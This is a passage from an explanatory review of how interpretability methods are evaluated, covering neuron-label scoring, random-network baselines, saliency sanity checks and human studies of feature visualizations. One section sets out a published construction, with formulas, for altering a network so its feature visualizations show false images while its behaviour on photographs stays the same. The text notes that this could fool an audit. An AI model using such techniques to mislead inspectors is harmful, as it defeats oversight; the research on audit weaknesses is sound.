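"Animal" scores as high as "pet" on recall alone, and "dog" and "cat" score as high as "pet" on precision alone. Only IoU ranks the correct label, "pet", first. A very common way to check a label is to have people look at a neuron's top pictures and say whether the label fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this amounts to measuring only recall, so "animal" would get full marks however many people took part.

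Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests for any scoring method. The missing-labels test starts from a correct label and randomly deletes about half the cases in which it applies, which makes the label too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random cases until the label applies about twice as often, which makes it too broad. A good method should give the damaged label a lower score. They ran both tests on real units in image and language models and on idealized units that match a concept perfectly. A method passed only if the score fell for more than 90% of units every time.

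Five of 18 methods passed: F1, IoU, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the ordinary correlation that OpenAI uses. But correlation passed only when the inputs were sampled evenly. It failed the extra-labels test on a sample that imitated OpenAI's mixture, with 25 inputs from the strongest activations and 25 chosen at random. With that mixture, the score on real units fell for only about 60% of the labels that had been made too broad, compared with 99.9% under even sampling.

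As with "2001", the cause is that a small random sample usually misses rare cases. If a concept applies to one input in 1,000, a label that covers those inputs and as many others will be wrong on about one input in 1,000, and 25 random inputs will include none of these errors about 97.5% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why labels with such high scores did so poorly in the audit.

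Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the scoring methods on units whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and measured how reliably correct labels outranked wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, evenly sampled correlation scored 0.88 and the mixture of top and random inputs scored 0.66. The mixture is somewhat informative, but it is a poor basis for trusting any one label. Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed both, yet they are concerned about its high sensitivity to a unit's average activation.

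### A reply from sparse autoencoder research

Cunningham and colleagues had foreseen part of this criticism. They scored their autoencoder's features with OpenAI's method and found them far easier to label than neurons, random directions or the directions found by two standard statistical techniques. The advantage was large in the model's early layers and almost gone in the last. Because a mixture of top and random excerpts might make any unit look easy to label, they repeated the scoring with random excerpts alone, as Bills and colleagues had done. The scores were much lower, but the autoencoder features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in the early layers.

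They argue that random excerpts even understate the advantage. A rarely active feature will have few strong activations in five random excerpts, so the correlation depends mostly on weak ones.

This is a good reply to the objection that the top excerpts alone produced the ranking. It is less clear that it answers the objection that the labels are too broad, because the random excerpts in their protocol had to show some variation in the feature's activation. That rule excludes excerpts where the feature never activates, which are the ones where a label such as "stop" leads to wrong predictions. Gao and colleagues' warning suggests that such errors would be most common among narrow features, the kind autoencoders are built to find.

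Comparing methods also reveals little about the quality of individual labels. Cunningham and colleagues printed the scores of the first five features in one layer, without selecting for quality: 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. These may well be better than the scores for neurons, but the phrase "highly interpretable" in the paper's title is generous. Whether a network with random weights would produce similar scores is a separate question.

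### Scoring methods in 2026

The *oai_token-act-pair* page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing units and their labels, still offers OpenAI's method for writing labels, with newer models such as GPT-4o as the writer. Researchers can test labels with several methods that need less computation than simulation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents the fullest set.

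Two of the methods Paulo and colleagues used test a label by having a language model classify text with it. In detection, the model is given the label and a set of passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given the label and passages with certain tokens marked, and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. They tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. The test therefore includes weak activations, and a label scores lower if it also fits text that doesn't activate the feature.

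Paulo and colleagues could afford so many passages because the scoring model only has to answer yes or no for each. With an open model from Meta as the scorer, scoring 100,000 features would cost about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheapest form of simulation. Another method, which uses a small model to measure how close the label is in meaning to each passage, would cost about $50. It agreed much less with human ratings than fuzzing did, so they suggest it for quick first checks.

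The wider sampling showed that labels written from top examples were better at rejecting passages that did not activate the feature, but worse at recognizing those that activated it weakly. Labels written from examples across the whole range covered more, though some became too vague to be useful. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing on the top examples alone would have missed this difference.

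Detection still has trouble with rare errors. If one inactive passage in 1,000 contains the case that a label gets wrong, a sample of 100 will include it about 9.5% of the time, which is much better than 0.5% but still low. Even when it does, a single wrong answer among 200 would barely change the score. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive passages needs more work.

To catch such an error reliably, a researcher has to test the neuron on text that fits the label, as Huang and colleagues did when they had GPT-3.5 write sentences for each label. But Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests based only on generated inputs favour labels that are too narrow, because those inputs don't include examples of what the label leaves out. Huang and colleagues' audit avoided this by also searching a corpus for whatever activated the neuron.

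All these methods test what activates a unit. Intervention scoring, also from Paulo and colleagues, tests a label for the unit's effect on the output. They change a feature's activation while the model writes, then measure how much easier it becomes for another model to guess the label from the resulting text. One feature in Google's Gemma made the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activated it had no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. On average, features that scored worse at fuzzing scored slightly better on intervention scoring, so a poor score for an input-based label doesn't mean that a feature has no simple role.

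## Would a network that has learned nothing give the same result?

A label can hold up on new sentences without reflecting anything the network learned, because the pattern may come from the text, the network's layout or the analysis itself. To check for this, researchers use a random baseline. They run the same analysis on something that cannot contain what they are looking for, such as the dead fish in a famous brain study, and see whether they find it anyway.

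### The salmon in the scanner

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. For each small cube of the scan, the researchers tested whether the signal differed between the photographs and the rest periods. They counted a cube as active if noise alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 tries, and they ignored clusters of fewer than three cubes. A cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity met both criteria, as did a smaller one in its spinal column.

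A threshold of one in 1,000 is strict for a single test but not for a whole scan. A typical scan has 130,000 cubes, so noise alone would push about 130 of them over the threshold. The signals in neighbouring cubes also tend to rise and fall together, partly because the software blurs the images before the analysis. The false alarms therefore form clumps, which look like brain regions.

Bennett and colleagues then repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for the number of tests. One limited the chance of any false alarm in the scan to 5%, and the other limited the expected share of false alarms among the active cubes to 5%. Neither left any active cubes, even when the researchers relaxed the limit to 25%. But the paper's only figure shows the uncorrected result, with the active clusters marked on the fish.

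This error differs from circular analysis because it lets pure noise into the selection. It was also common. In 2008, about a quarter of the relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* did not report corrected results, and *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a figure of 41% for 241 studies from 2007 to 2012.

### Randomizing the weights

For a neural network, the equivalent test is to keep the arrangement of layers and connections, replace the weights with random numbers and rerun the whole analysis on the same inputs. If the random network gives the same result as the trained one, the result is not evidence of learning. Le and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they tested their cat neuron against the best neuron in the untrained network.

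The photographs had no effect on the dead salmon, so everything in its scan was noise. A random network does process its input, and its activations for a cat differ from its activations for a car. Correcting for the number of tests cannot remove these differences, so researchers have to compare the trained network with the random one directly.

### Saliency maps of a random classifier

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this test to methods that mark the pixels behind a classifier's decision. The simplest, the gradient, measures for each pixel how much the classifier's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Other methods adjust the gradient to produce cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation, for example, discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.

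"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 in 17 steps, from the layers nearest the output down to the input, and redrew the saliency maps at each step. The maps changed for the gradient method and for Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation did not change at any step.

Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers. But the signs of the pixel values, which indicate whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, stopped matching the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

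In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorized more than 95% of the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. If a map stays the same after someone randomly reassigns the diagnoses in a set of CT scans, it can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

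### Why an outline persuades

Some methods multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness, which can make the object appear in the map even if the classifier has learned nothing. Suppose five neighbouring pixels in a picture of a white digit on black have brightnesses of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and a random network gives them gradients of 0.4, −0.9, −0.6, 0.8 and 0.3. The products are 0, 0, −0.6, 0.8 and 0. Any other nonzero gradients would also mark the two white pixels and leave the rest blank, so a map that ignores signs will show the digit.

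Convolution, the operation that image classifiers use to scan a picture, can also produce outlines. A convolutional layer moves a small grid of weights across the picture and, at each position, either responds or stays at zero. In an even patch of sky, every position responds alike, so the pixels get the same gradient. At the edge of a wing, some positions respond and others don't, so the gradient changes there. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a single-layer network and suggested that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

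Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no classifier, and got pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. Anyone looking at the junco knows it is a bird and expects a good explanation to mark it, so an outline of the bird looks like the classifier's reason. They call this a risk of confirmation bias. A map that always outlines the main object will look right whenever that object is the right answer, whatever the classifier relied on.

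*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the result of the randomization test depends on the images. The researchers built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and trained one network to name a shape and another to name a digit. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and both gave clearly different maps for a random network. Guided backpropagation can therefore respond to what a network has learned when an image contains more than one object. But a reader still can't tell from the map of an ordinary photograph with one object whether the network's training influenced it.

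### Autoencoders on random language models

Szegedy and colleagues and Bolukbasi and colleagues had compared neurons with random directions, but only inside trained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomized the networks themselves. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each model:

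- the ordinary trained model
- a model in which random numbers, with the same mean and variance as the originals, replaced all the weights
- a model randomized in the same way except for its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token on entry, and the matching weights at the output
- the model as it stood before training began
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of a token's embedding each time the token occurred

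The researchers picked 100 random features from each autoencoder, had a Llama model from Meta label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing, where 0.5 is chance. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance.

The features from random networks look sensible at first. One activated most strongly on "Stark" in a text about the Starkville symphony orchestra, in the name of a lighting company and in "Tony Stark". Its label, which described nouns for people or entities with authority over something, was wrong. Another responded to "trainers", meaning both sports shoes and people who train others. Each of these features responds to a single token. A random network gives "Stark" the same embedding every time, which produces a recognizable pattern that an autoencoder can find. The control lacks this consistency, which would explain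 its low scores.

Heap and colleagues therefore used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If all the activation in a feature's top examples falls on one token, the entropy is 0 bits, and if it is spread evenly over eight tokens, the entropy is 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, while in the random ones it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. The control had high entropy at every layer, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and a good label score, as one would expect of a concept that many different words can express.

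One reply is that autoencoders describe random networks correctly, because random networks preserve real structure in their input. Suppose a token's activations are 2a + 3b, where a and b are the directions of two concepts. A layer that multiplies by random weights W turns this into 2Wa + 3Wb, which still combines two directions with the same strengths. Real layers also include steps other than multiplication, but in toy experiments the structure survived those too. Heap and colleagues accept that an autoencoder might be faithfully describing this simple computation. They also found hints that random layers can create such structure, and left open which effect matters more. In either case, the mistake is to credit the features to training.

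Another reply is that label scores did separate trained from random networks in Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, which studied a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their random versions of small models scored relatively low, and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. That narrowing is worrying because people mostly want to interpret large models. Autoencoders also found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because single words are rare and already carry meaning, while a chess idea such as a knight fork need not be rare. We may therefore learn little about one kind of data from a random baseline on another.

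The study sampled only 100 features per autoencoder and repeated the runs with different random seeds only for the smallest model. It also compared averages, so it doesn't imply that any particular feature of a trained model is an artefact. An earlier version was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The newer title focuses on the failure of the scores, which fits the evidence better.

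### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model trained and randomized part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder's weights. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, let each direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.)

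On activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B, the soft-frozen version came close to the fully trained one. It explained 79% of the variation in the activations, against 85%, and its features had an average label score of 0.88, against 0.90. In an editing test, the researchers swapped feature values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing the language spoken there. The soft-frozen version did at least as well as the fully trained one.

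But a soft-frozen decoder is not fully random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of 0.6 perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning.

The two strictly frozen versions did worse. They explained about 60% of the variation and scored 0.57 to 0.63 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder features had label scores above 0.7. The claim that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders is therefore fair for the soft-frozen version but too strong for these two. Even in these two, the researchers still trained the unfrozen parts on 500 million tokens.

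The frozen decoder did match full training on one measure, a test of how well a single feature predicts a concept such as the topic of a news story. Both scored 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will track almost any concept by chance. The search here covered 73,728 features, so it has the same problem as the salmon study.

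Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation. Three types recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and nearly all of those were the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The artificial directions were active independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text, but the researchers expect more realistic data to make the task harder.

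### Four failure modes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects such results and argues for treating interpretability explanations as statistical estimates. Its opening example is a BERT model with random weights. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then looked for directions in each layer that correlated with whether the review was positive. They found several at the usual 5% threshold without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they expect a correction to remove them.

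A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correction doesn't remove this result, because the activations do contain information about the sentiment. A BERT with random weights still assigns "awful" the same embedding every time, and a probe can learn that reviews whose activations carry a trace of that embedding tend to be negative.

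The position paper separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error.** The result comes from noise or from too little data, and a different sample or random seed would change it. The uncorrected correlations are an example.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. If a neuron responds to citations, dialogue and Korean text, for instance, no single-concept label will describe it well.
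- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as when different circuits account for the same behaviour.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** Researchers measure one thing and report another, for example by presenting a probe's success as evidence that the network computes sentiment.

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and random baselines catch much of the mismatch between measurement and claim. The researchers regard non-identifiability as the deepest problem, because two rival explanations of a trained network might both beat every random network. In their example, someone can alter a picture so that its saliency map changes arbitrarily while the classifier's output stays the same, so the output does not determine the map.

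### A low bar

The researchers also turn the random baseline into a formal test. They run the analysis on the trained network and on B random ones, and count the number k of random networks that do at least as well. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if training made no difference, is then (1 + k) / (B + 1). With 100 random networks and none as good as the trained one, it is 1/101, or about 0.01.

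They applied the test to probes, with 100 random versions of each model. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random BERTs. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. A third experiment tested whether a small Pythia model represents where places are. Probes could explain about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the embeddings of place names alone. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, so by the last layers the trained model was far ahead of the random ones. The comparison therefore supports a smaller but more credible claim, that training adds some geographic information to what the embeddings already contain.

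The test measures how much the trained layers add, so failing it doesn't mean that the information is missing. The researchers say that much of the information about parts of speech is already in the embeddings and survives random layers.

Passing this test is, in their words, "a low bar". It shows that training affected the result. Narrower questions need other baselines, such as randomizing a single block of layers or using a partly trained network. Passing also doesn't show that the explanation is right. For example, one neuron in GPT-2 XL activates on "don't stop" and "can't stop". If no neuron in a random copy of the network did so, the real neuron would pass easily, but the label "stop" would still be too broad for it.

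## Do feature visualizations help people predict what a unit does?

A comparison with a random network can show that an explanation depends on training, but not that it is useful to the reader. One way to test usefulness is to ask people to predict what a unit will do. Researchers have done this in several experiments with feature visualizations, which are synthetic images made to activate a unit as strongly as possible.

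### How a feature visualization is made

Feature visualization uses the gradient of the unit's activation to alter an image, whereas the simplest saliency maps only display a gradient. The program starts with random noise, computes the gradient, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. If brightening one pixel slightly would raise the activation by 0.3 and brightening another by the same amount would lower it by 0.1, the program brightens the first and darkens the second by a third as much.

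On its own, this procedure mostly produces noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the result as a kind of optical illusion for neural networks, full of fine patterns that strongly activate the unit but don't occur in real photographs. They don't fully understand where the patterns come from, but layers that skip positions as they scan the picture seem to be part of the cause, because they leave a checkerboard in the gradient.

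To get a recognizable image, researchers add constraints. One kind penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the picture at each step, which removes noise but also discourages real edges. Another shifts, resizes or rotates the picture at random before each step. If a pattern of alternating black and white pixels adds 5 to the activation in one position and subtracts 5 when it moves by one pixel, its effects cancel out over many random shifts, while a broad curve still excites the unit. The strongest constraints use a second model, trained on real pictures, to keep the image looking like a photograph.

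Each image in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps to make. Before each step, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. It also represented the image in a way that makes fine patterns form more slowly.

### What the constraints and the selection add

A visualization's natural look therefore comes partly from the constraints researchers add. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a scale from no constraint, which produces noise, to the strongest constraint, which is showing real pictures from the dataset. Stronger constraints make the images more realistic but can make it unclear which parts come from the network and which from the constraint. A viewer who trusts an image because it looks like fur or feathers is relying partly on the constraint.

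A single image can also mislead people about what a unit does. One visualization in the article showed two eyes and downward curves, so the unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images at once, with a reward for making them differ. Some had no eyes, so the researchers revised their guess to fur texture. Pictures from the dataset were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. But the researchers warn that rewarding variety can also make unrelated things appear, such as eyes.

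Researchers also choose which units to show. In the article, the researchers noted that they had picked the random directions on display by hand for interpretability. For ordinary units, they published visualizations of every channel in GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), so anyone could check whether those in the article were typical. A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the picture, and most of these experiments treat a channel as one unit.

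### What researchers claimed for the images

In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) introduced many people to feature visualizations. They generated a banana-like pattern from a classifier, but only after requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as in photographs. They wrote that their techniques help explain how networks classify and check what a network has learned. For example, the images generated for "dumbbell" always included a muscular arm, and the researchers suggested that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without one.

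They also ran the method on photographs, strengthening whatever a layer already responded to, so that clouds turned into birds. They acknowledged that a network can "over-interpret an image", much as children see shapes in clouds. Olah and colleagues later wrote that such pictures had caused a great deal of excitement. With *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah and Satyanarayan released a software library called Lucid, along with notebooks that let anyone reproduce such images by clicking a button.

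*Feature Visualization* calls feature visualization one of the most promising methods in the field but adds that by itself it "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Google Research's announcement, published the same day and also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), leaves that limit out of its summary and says the researchers could visualize what every neuron in GoogLeNet detects.

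By 2020, researchers were describing feature visualizations more confidently. Olah and colleagues argued that a visualization "establishes a causal link", because the program added everything in the image to make the neuron fire more. In slides for a talk that year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah wrote that a visualization "confirms" that one neuron responds to a whole arrangement of snout, eyes and fur. He also described using the images as "variable names" for neurons, and said his team understood about 3,000 of some 10,000 neurons quite well, having studied them with many techniques.

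The causal argument is partly right. The procedure raises the unit's activation, so something in the final image must excite the unit. But the constraints also shape the image, so some of its features, like the stray eyes in the 2017 warning, may not be needed to excite the unit. An image made to excite a unit also doesn't show how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. Nobody seems to have tested whether people could predict those responses for units in a network's middle layers until October 2020, seven months after Olah and colleagues called a visualization plus top-activating examples a strong argument.

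### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on units in InceptionV1. People saw nine reference images that activated a unit very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one that activated the unit strongly and one that activated it weakly, and were asked to choose the strong one. Random guesses would be correct 50% of the time. In some trials the reference images were synthetic, made with the 2017 method, and in others they were real photographs, included as a simple baseline.

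In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% (±4) of the time with synthetic references and 92% (±2) with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. Without references, they were close to chance.

If a person knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. Under this simple model, people knew the answer in 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. The visualizations helped, but less than photographs that anyone could find by searching the dataset.

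In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was larger, with 72% accuracy for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. Experts had no statistically significant advantage over lay people. When people saw only one strongly activating reference image, as in many publications, accuracy fell to about 64% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

The first experiment also included units that *Feature Visualization* or the researchers had picked as easy to interpret. People did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen units, but the difference was not significant. This is some evidence that published examples are not unusually easy to interpret, though a test with ten participants could have missed a modest advantage.

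One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as reference images when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to know how a unit responds to natural images, so the test should use them. This is a good answer if the goal is prediction. But a person could pick the right photograph because it shares a background with the references, without knowing which part excites the unit. The main advantage that *Feature Visualization* claimed over dataset examples was separating causes from things that accompany them, and this experiment didn't test that claim.

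### Predicting what happens when part of a picture is covered

Questions from reviewers and audiences about what causes a unit to activate led to a follow-up study by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch over a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. People had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. For example, if a visualization shows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes, a viewer should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

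The study involved 323 crowd workers, plus two of the researchers as experts. The main comparison had 50 workers for each type of reference, and each worker saw only one type. Chance was again 50%. Workers who saw no references got 60% right, and those who saw synthetic images got 67% (68% in the abstract). Workers who saw photographs, photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images got 66 to 67%.

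So the synthetic images helped, but the advantage claimed for them did not appear. Olah and colleagues had recommended looking at both kinds of image together, but in this task the combination was no better than either kind alone. The two experts, who had designed the experiment, did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers.

Much of the performance also came from general knowledge about pictures. Always choosing the copy whose main object was still visible was correct about 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose patch covered the plainer region, though neither rule uses information about the unit.

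The task may understate what people had learned. A square patch of fixed size can't isolate every cause, and for some photographs the two patches had nearly the same effect, which made the question hard for anyone. People tended to do better when the effects differed more. One unit that apparently responded to yellow and black was easy, but on most units people scored at or just above chance.

### Are larger networks easier to interpret?

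There was some reason to hope that networks newer than InceptionV1, which dates from 2014, would be easier to interpret, because if superposition comes from a shortage of neurons, a larger network should need less of it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine vision models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Some had trained on about a million images, and others had first trained on 400 million.

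The researchers chose 84 units at random from each model and gave crowd workers the two-photograph task from 2020. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every model. No model was easier than GoogLeNet, and people did slightly worse on the newest designs. Synthetic images again helped less than photographs for every model the researchers tested with both.

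Researchers had developed the visualization method largely on GoogLeNet, so low scores for newer models might reflect poorly tuned images. The study adjusted the main settings automatically for each model to limit this problem. Photographs, which need no such tuning, also became no more helpful with scale. A network trained to resist adversarial examples, which are pictures subtly altered to fool a classifier, gave much more useful synthetic images than its ordinary counterpart, though photographs were still far more helpful for it.

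The most worrying result came from making the questions slightly harder. The standard question uses the two photographs in the dataset that activate the unit most and least. For two of the models, the researchers replaced them with slightly less extreme photographs, such as one at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when people had photographs as references and fell close to chance when they had synthetic images. The 82% accuracy reported in 2020 therefore applies to an unusually easy question, as Borowski and colleagues had said it might.

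Zimmermann and colleagues defend the harder version of the task by arguing that each unit's activations follow a distribution with a single smooth peak, so slightly less extreme pictures should activate the unit for the same reasons. That is less certain, because La Rosa and colleagues found units that respond to different things at different activation levels. Either way, seeing the most extreme pictures told people little about how the unit responds to slightly less extreme ones.

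### Networks altered to produce false images

Results like these don't show whether the visualizations are misleading or people misread good ones. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined the visualizations themselves, starting with networks they had deliberately altered.

Researchers added a few units to InceptionV1 so that a "feather" unit would still respond to photographs of feathers but its visualization would show a donut. One added unit, E, is a small classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Two more units compute max(0, F − k(1 − E)) and max(0, D − kE), where F and D are the activations of the existing feather and donut units and k is a large number. The deceptive "feather" unit adds the results, so it outputs F for photographs and D for synthetic images.

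Suppose k is 100, and a photograph of a feather gives F = 8 and D = 0.5. E is 1 for a photograph, so the feather part is 8 and the donut part is max(0, 0.5 − 100) = 0. The total is 8, the same as for the original unit. While a program is making a visualization, E is 0. The feather part is then max(0, F − 100) = 0 and the donut part is D, so the program raises the total by drawing a donut. The classifier can easily tell visualizations from photographs because a visualization starts as noise and never looks much like a photograph. It was right 99.49% of the time.

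Geirhos and colleagues used this design to shuffle the visualizations of a whole layer and to make units' visualizations show the Mona Lisa. Changing every visualization in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their other method needs no classifier. Visualizations usually drive a unit's activation far above anything a photograph produces, so the researchers added a component that stays at zero for photographs and takes over only at higher activations. In the network ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

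This part matters for audits, though it doesn't show that anyone's published visualizations are wrong. A company could in principle alter its own model before a regulator inspected it with feature visualizations, but Geirhos and colleagues say they don't know whether that will ever be realistic.

### A test on an ordinary network

For the second part, they left InceptionV1 unaltered and chose the units in its last layer, whose meaning is known because there is one for each class. If an image made for the "cat" unit shows what matters about cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

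For each layer, they measured how similar a visualization's activations were to those of photographs of the same class. They put the result on a scale where 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes. Suppose two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.5, and a cat photograph and an airplane photograph have a correlation of 0.3. A cat visualization whose correlation with cat photographs is 0.3 would score 0.

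Visualizations scored close to 0 on similarity through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third. In many of the low-scoring layers, a cat visualization was no more similar to a cat photograph than a pizza picture was. The researchers accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but the mismatch extended into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects.

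They conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is broader than the experiment, which tested one method on the last-layer units of one network. A visualization can also show what a unit responds to even if it takes an unusual route through the earlier layers, and Borowski and colleagues' participants learned something from visualizations of middle-layer units. Still, the result undermines using a visualization to describe the steps by which a network recognizes a cat.

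### What a maximum can guarantee

The third part is a mathematical proof about any function that turns an input into a number, so it applies to both ordinary and altered networks. A feature visualization shows which input gives the highest activation and, at best, which gives the lowest. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well anyone could predict the activation for other inputs from those two points alone.

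In an invented example, two units each take as input a picture of only two pixels, with brightnesses x and y between 0 and 1. One unit's activation is 0.9x + 0.1y and the other's is 0.1x + 0.9y. Both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualizations are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, one activation is 0.9 and the other is 0.1. Nobody could tell from the visualization which unit they had, or whether its activation for this image would be nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

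The proof extends this to much more complicated functions. If a unit's activation runs from 0 to 1, a constant guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. Someone who knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network cannot use the two extreme inputs to guarantee a smaller error. A better guarantee requires strong extra knowledge, for instance that the activation is a linear function of a single number. Someone who knows that the activation changes slowly enough as the picture changes can at least tell which end of the range it is nearer to.

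A method can often work without being guaranteed to. The proof allows for the worst possible network, but real networks have regularities that people can exploit, which is presumably why people did better than chance. Much the same is true of top-activating photographs, which also show only an extreme of the unit's range.

### Visualizations as a source of hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualizations for exploration but not for confirming a claim. They advise researchers to combine them with other evidence such as dataset examples, though they cite work in which people manipulated those too. They also ask anyone who proposes a new method to run the similarity test on it. The test can show that a method is bad, but passing it doesn't prove that a method is good. Coherent-looking images, like those that a 2026 method generated for autoencoder features, can't replace the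 test.

The researchers who developed the images sometimes used them in this exploratory way. With the dog-fur unit, they made a guess from one image, revised it after seeing more, and checked it against real pictures. Olah and colleagues likewise gave seven lines of evidence for curve detectors, only one of which was the visualization.

It is less clear whether visualizations suggest better hypotheses than photographs do. The experiments found no such advantage on average, but visualizations could still be especially useful for a few units. The dumbbells are a plausible example. If every photograph of a dumbbell includes an arm, the photographs can't show whether the arm affects the classification, but an arm that keeps appearing in synthetic images is a reason to suspect that it does. Showing the classifier dumbbells lying on the floor would test this, but Mordvintsev and colleagues did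 not report doing so.

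## How much of a model's behaviour does a circuit diagram explain?

Feature visualizations and top-activating examples describe one unit at a time. To explain how a network gets from an input to an answer, researchers also have to show how its parts work together, usually with a circuit diagram. The diagram leaves out most of the network, so its value depends on how much of the behaviour the parts it shows can account for.

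### How researchers find a circuit

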